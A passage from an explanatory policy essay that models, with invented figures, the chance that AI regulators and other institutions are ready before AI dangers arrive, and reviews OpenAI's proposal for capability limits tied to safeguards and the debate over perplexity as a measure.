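The official method can also work from just two data points, and assumes compound growth, meaning the same percentage increase every year. This suits some quantities but not a score with a maximum. Country B's score rose from 28 to 40 in the past year, an increase of 43%. Four more years of 43% growth would take it to 167, which is above the maximum of 100.

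When a target has no number, the United Nations counts any indicator that improves by at least 2% a year as on track. Country A rose from 58 to 60, or 3.4%, so it would qualify, although it will reach the level it needs six years late. In 2021 the cutoff was 1%, so an indicator improving by 1.5% a year would have lost its "on track" label when the cutoff rose.

Regional averages can also hide countries that have not met a target. In *A note on assessing progress towards the SDG targets*, D'Orazio and Gennari examined undernourishment figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Eastern Asia as a whole had already met the target, but two of its five countries had not. They warn that agencies using different methods often reach contradictory results.

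The UN's experts sometimes overrule the formula. It used a count of stored plant samples to rate the target for preserving the genetic diversity of crops and farm animals as on track. The experts sensibly lowered the rating because many livestock breeds were still at risk. Someone assessing readiness for AI should be equally willing to overrule a rating based on a rising count of published strategies.

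### Treating both dates as uncertain

The UN's note is about how likely the world is to meet each target, but the labels aren't probabilities. A ratio of 1.2 means a country has some slack, but it doesn't show how likely that slack is to be enough.

For a country making steady progress towards a fixed level, the ratio also equals the time available divided by the time needed. Country B has 4 years and needs 3.3, which again gives 1.2. An assessor can therefore turn the ratio into a probability by estimating how uncertain each time is.

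Suppose, with invented figures, that a new AI regulator has a median lead time of four years, and the danger it must handle has a median arrival time of three years. Each time is equally likely to be longer or shorter than its median. The regulator will probably be late, but it could be ready in time if it finishes sooner than expected or the danger arrives later.

Both times follow a *lognormal* distribution in this example. It suits waiting times because they can't be negative and because a project can overrun by much more than it can finish early. The logarithms of the times follow an ordinary bell curve, on which doubling and halving a time are equal steps in opposite directions. A project with a median time of four years is therefore as likely to take more than eight years as less than two.

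The standard deviation of the logarithm describes the spread. It is 0.5 for the lead time and 0.6 for the arrival time.

| Invented figures | Median | Log standard deviation | Range with about a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 4 years | 0.5 | 2.4 to 6.6 years |
| Arrival time | 3 years | 0.6 | 1.6 to 5.5 years |

The regulator is ready in time if the arrival time divided by the lead time is more than 1. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two logarithms, so the assessor needs the chance that this difference is above zero. Its middle value is

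ln 3 − ln 4 = −0.288

If the two times are independent, the square of the difference's standard deviation is the sum of the two squares:

√(0.5² + 0.6²) = √0.61 = 0.781

Dividing −0.288 by 0.781 gives −0.37, so the middle of the bell curve is 0.37 standard deviations on the late side of zero. The normal distribution function, which most spreadsheets can calculate, converts −0.37 into a chance of about 36% of being ready in time.

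| Invented figures | Median lead time | Median arrival time | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 4 years | 3 years | 36% |
| Half the lead time | 2 years | 3 years | 70% |
| Half the arrival time | 4 years | 1.5 years | 10% |
| Half of both | 2 years | 1.5 years | 36% |

The last row returns to 36% because the calculation depends on the ratio of the two medians, which stays at 0.75 when institutions become twice as fast and the danger arrives twice as soon.

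With the same spreads, country A's ratio of 0.4 gives a 12% chance of being ready in time, and country B's ratio of 1.2 gives 59%. The UN's cutoff for "on track", 0.95, would correspond to about 47%. To be 90% confident of being ready in time, an institution would need a ratio of about 2.7. If the danger has a median arrival time of three years, the institution's median lead time could be at most about thirteen months, which few of the institutions in earlier sections could have managed.

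The 36% depends on the estimates behind it. It falls to 27% if the median arrival time is two and a half years and rises to 43% if it is three and a half. Doubling both spreads also raises it to 43%, because greater uncertainty pushes the result towards 50%. This last increase doesn't mean the outlook has improved, only that the estimates are more likely to be badly wrong.

### When the two dates are linked

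So far the calculation has treated the regulator's progress and the arrival of the danger as unrelated. Correlation measures how closely they move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to +1 (always in the same direction). If the logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference shrinks:

√(0.5² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6) = √0.31 = 0.557

The middle value is still −0.288, but it is now 0.52 standard deviations on the late side, and the chance of being ready in time falls to 30%. The regulator was relying on luck, such as the danger arriving late while the work went quickly, and such luck is rarer when the two times tend to be short or long together. The same correlation helps an institution that expects to be early, because it makes bad luck rarer.

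| Invented figures | Correlation −0.5 | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 38% | 36% | 30% |
| Half the lead time | 66% | 70% | 77% |
| Half the arrival time | 15% | 10% | 4% |

One reason to expect a positive correlation is that the AI progress that brings the danger closer can also speed up institutions' work. An agency could use AI to draft rules and sort incident reports. In the invented 60-month timetable for an inspectorate, suppose AI halves the six months for writing a proposal and the twelve for writing rules. That saves only nine months, or 15%, because the legislature still has to vote and the agency still has to hire people. A 15% saving would cut the regulator's median lead time from 4 years to 3.4 and, with no correlation, raise its chance of being ready in time from 36% to 44%.

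Faster AI progress may also change the politics. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support for four California bills, including some it had not endorsed before. Lehane gave the recent jump in capabilities as the reason. This is evidence that progress can soften a company's opposition, but weak evidence that it shortens lead times, because all four bills had already passed the legislature.

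There are also reasons to expect the opposite link, where rapid progress could make the danger arrive early and the institution late. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that lawmaking becomes difficult when passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models, and that defenders may still be dealing with one powerful hacking model when an open version appears. Nobody has enough completed cases to measure the correlation, so an assessor should calculate the result for several values of it.

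A crisis can link the dates too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. A government usually needs longer to respond. If a minor incident alarms it well before the main danger arrives, the reform that follows may still be in time. But if it starts only when the main danger appears, it will be late by the full time it needs to prepare. The two dates are then closely linked, and the chance of being ready in time is zero.

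### The slowest necessary function

A country usually needs several institutions to work at once. Suppose that handling an AI incident requires one institution to detect it, another to order a shutdown and a third to restore the services that depended on the AI system. Suppose also that their chances of being ready in time are 90%, 80% and 30%, respectively.

The country's chance of having all three is at most 30%, the chance of having the least likely one, even though the average of the three is 67%. If the three are independent, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22%. It could be lower still if restoration tends to be ready when something else isn't.

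The same applies to dates. If the three functions will be ready in 2028, 2029 and 2033, the country will be ready in 2033, although the average date is 2030.

If money is short, it is usually best spent on the weakest function. Making the shutdown power certain would raise the country's chance of being ready in time from 22% to 27%, while raising the chance for restoration from 30% to 60% would bring it to 43%.

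Multiplying the functions' chances of being ready gives too low a figure when they face the same danger. Suppose three regulators like the one in the earlier example each have a 36% chance, and their lead times don't affect one another. Multiplying gives a less than 5% chance that all three will be ready. Allowing for the danger's shared arrival date raises this to about 16%, because all three benefit if the danger comes late. If a single budget or law also governs all three, the figure will be higher still, because they will tend to succeed or fail together.

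Backups raise the chance of being ready. If either a company or a regulator can shut a system down, and each independently has a 50% chance of being ready, the chance that at least one is ready is 75%. The assessor therefore has to establish which functions are necessary and which can replace one another before combining probabilities.

### Updating the estimate

A forecast that a regulator has a 36% chance of being ready can't be checked until the danger arrives, and by then it is too late to correct the method. The assessor should therefore break the project into dated milestones and record a probability for each before its outcome is known.

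Each result then changes the main estimate. Imagine 100 regulators like this one, of which 36 will be ready in time and 64 won't. Suppose that 80% of those that will be ready would have their law passed by the end of next year, compared with 30% of the others. About 29 of the 36 and 19 of the 64 would then have a law. If the law passes on schedule, the chance of being ready rises to 29 / 48, or 60%. If it doesn't, 7 of the remaining 52 would be ready in time, so the chance drops to 14%.

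A good milestone has a date and a result that two people would judge the same way. "By 2 December 2027, the European Commission's list will show contact points for all 27 countries" meets this standard, while "The EU will improve enforcement" does not. Some milestones should also test the institution at work, for example by requiring an inspector to find a planted fault by a given date.

Forecasters commonly use the *Brier score* to measure accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes the score's two main components. *Calibration* means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Resolution* means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to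 those that don't.

Suppose two assessors forecast ten milestones, of which five are met. The first gives every milestone a 50% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish between the projects, and their Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). The second gives five milestones 80%, of which four are met, and the other five 20%, of which one is met. These forecasts are equally well calibrated, but their score is 0.16. Only the second set would help a government decide which project to rescue.

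### The record of forecasters

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends scoring forecasters on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record on an event that happens only once. An American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 and found that some people and methods did substantially better than the baseline. This is a good reason to find out who forecasts well before relying on anyone's longer-range dates.

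In an experiment from 2021 to 2023 described in the same review, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) underestimated AI progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual results were far out in the tail of their predicted distributions, so their ranges were too narrow as well as too low. If forecasters make the same mistake about dangerous capabilities, those capabilities will arrive sooner than their median forecast, and the 36% chance calculated for the invented regulator will be too high.

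Other projects are building longer records of forecasts. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The tournament asked about both near and distant events, partly to find out whether people who are accurate about the near future make different long-range forecasts from others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute also surveys a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month. One round, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI research, company valuations, hiring and data-centre construction. Those questions are mainly relevant to when advanced AI will arrive.

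Scored forecasts about institutions are much harder to find. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on a panel of 29 European experts who discussed EU rules in two rounds in mid-2024. They agreed that whether the rules lasted would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' original scope or technical details. Late standards have since helped to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, which supports the panel's view. But the study explored which policies the experts considered important and desirable, so it contains no dated probabilities to score.

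Until such records exist, an assessor can use the errors in past projections as a rough guide. Horn's projected dates for the year 2000 repairs were too late, while a straight line through the first two Solarium counts would have been far too optimistic. Since the errors go in both directions, the safest correction is to widen the range.

### Four responses to a negative margin

If an institution is likely to be late, its government can build faster, start sooner, narrow the requirement or delay the danger. These four options compare as follows in the regulator example, assuming no correlation.

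| Invented response | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|
| Wait a year before starting | 23% |
| Start today | 36% |
| Start today and cover only the most critical operators, for a median lead time of 3 years | 50% |
| Start today and delay the danger by a year | 51% |
| Start today and halve the lead time | 70% |

Building faster has the largest effect here, but halving the lead time may mean creating an institution without legal powers, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute. Starting sooner is possible with existing methods and requires only a willingness to spend money on a danger that may come later than expected or take a different form. The effect of waiting a year is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens during that year.

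A regulator can sensibly narrow the requirement by protecting the largest power stations first. But a government deceives itself if it redefines "critical" until everything on the list is ready, as the US Defense Department did with some of its computer systems.

Delaying the danger by a year has the same effect as having started the regulator a year earlier. Unlike the other responses, a delay can help every unfinished institution at once. But the benefit disappears if the institutions slow down too, and the delay also postpones any good the technology would have done.

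Leicht describes three ways to slow AI development. Governments could limit its inputs, such as the computing power companies use for research. They could set safety gates, which a company must pass before going further. Or they could set speed limits, which cap progress in a given period. He would combine all three in sequence. Input limits are the easiest to measure and agree on, but he considers them fairly easy to game. He also warns that if nobody works out the details in advance, alarmed politicians will turn to blunter measures, such as shutting down a company.

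### Limits on capability tied to safeguards

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a form of safety gate in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

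A gate like this is attractive because it delays arrival until the safeguard works, however long that takes, provided that companies obey the gate and it tests the right thing. With a fixed one-year pause, the regulator in the example still has only about an even chance of being ready.

Those conditions are still unmet. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

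Altman and Brockman suggest *perplexity* as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, which is about 2.3 for a perplexity of 10. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so progress at prediction is the best guide to progress overall.

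Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it because it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model later learns to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as its developers want. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two further objections from Anthropic. A limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the intervening time to find better ways to train models.

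OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores also hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 could have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

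Mowshowitz adds that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on how each company divides text into pieces and on its training data. He still wants companies to publish them, because a company's own scores over time can show whether its progress is speeding up. That is a good use of perplexity, but a limit shared by all companies would need comparable scores. Ajeya Cotra, whom he quotes, is more positive and calls perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. A colleague of hers at METR thinks limiting perplexity is much better than limiting computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

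The choice of measure affects the chance of being ready. Suppose that a perplexity limit is meant to delay the danger by a year, but companies make up nine months of that through reinforcement learning. The regulator's chance of being ready then rises from 36% to only 39%, instead of the 51% that a full year's delay would give. An assessor should therefore estimate how long a limit would delay the named capability, and confirm the estimate by testing that capability directly.

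Even a well-measured gate protects only the functions it tests. A gate that opens when a company can monitor its own models may open years before hospitals can install urgent software fixes. It also binds only the companies that accept it. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier, so the arrival date for a hospital depends on those models too.
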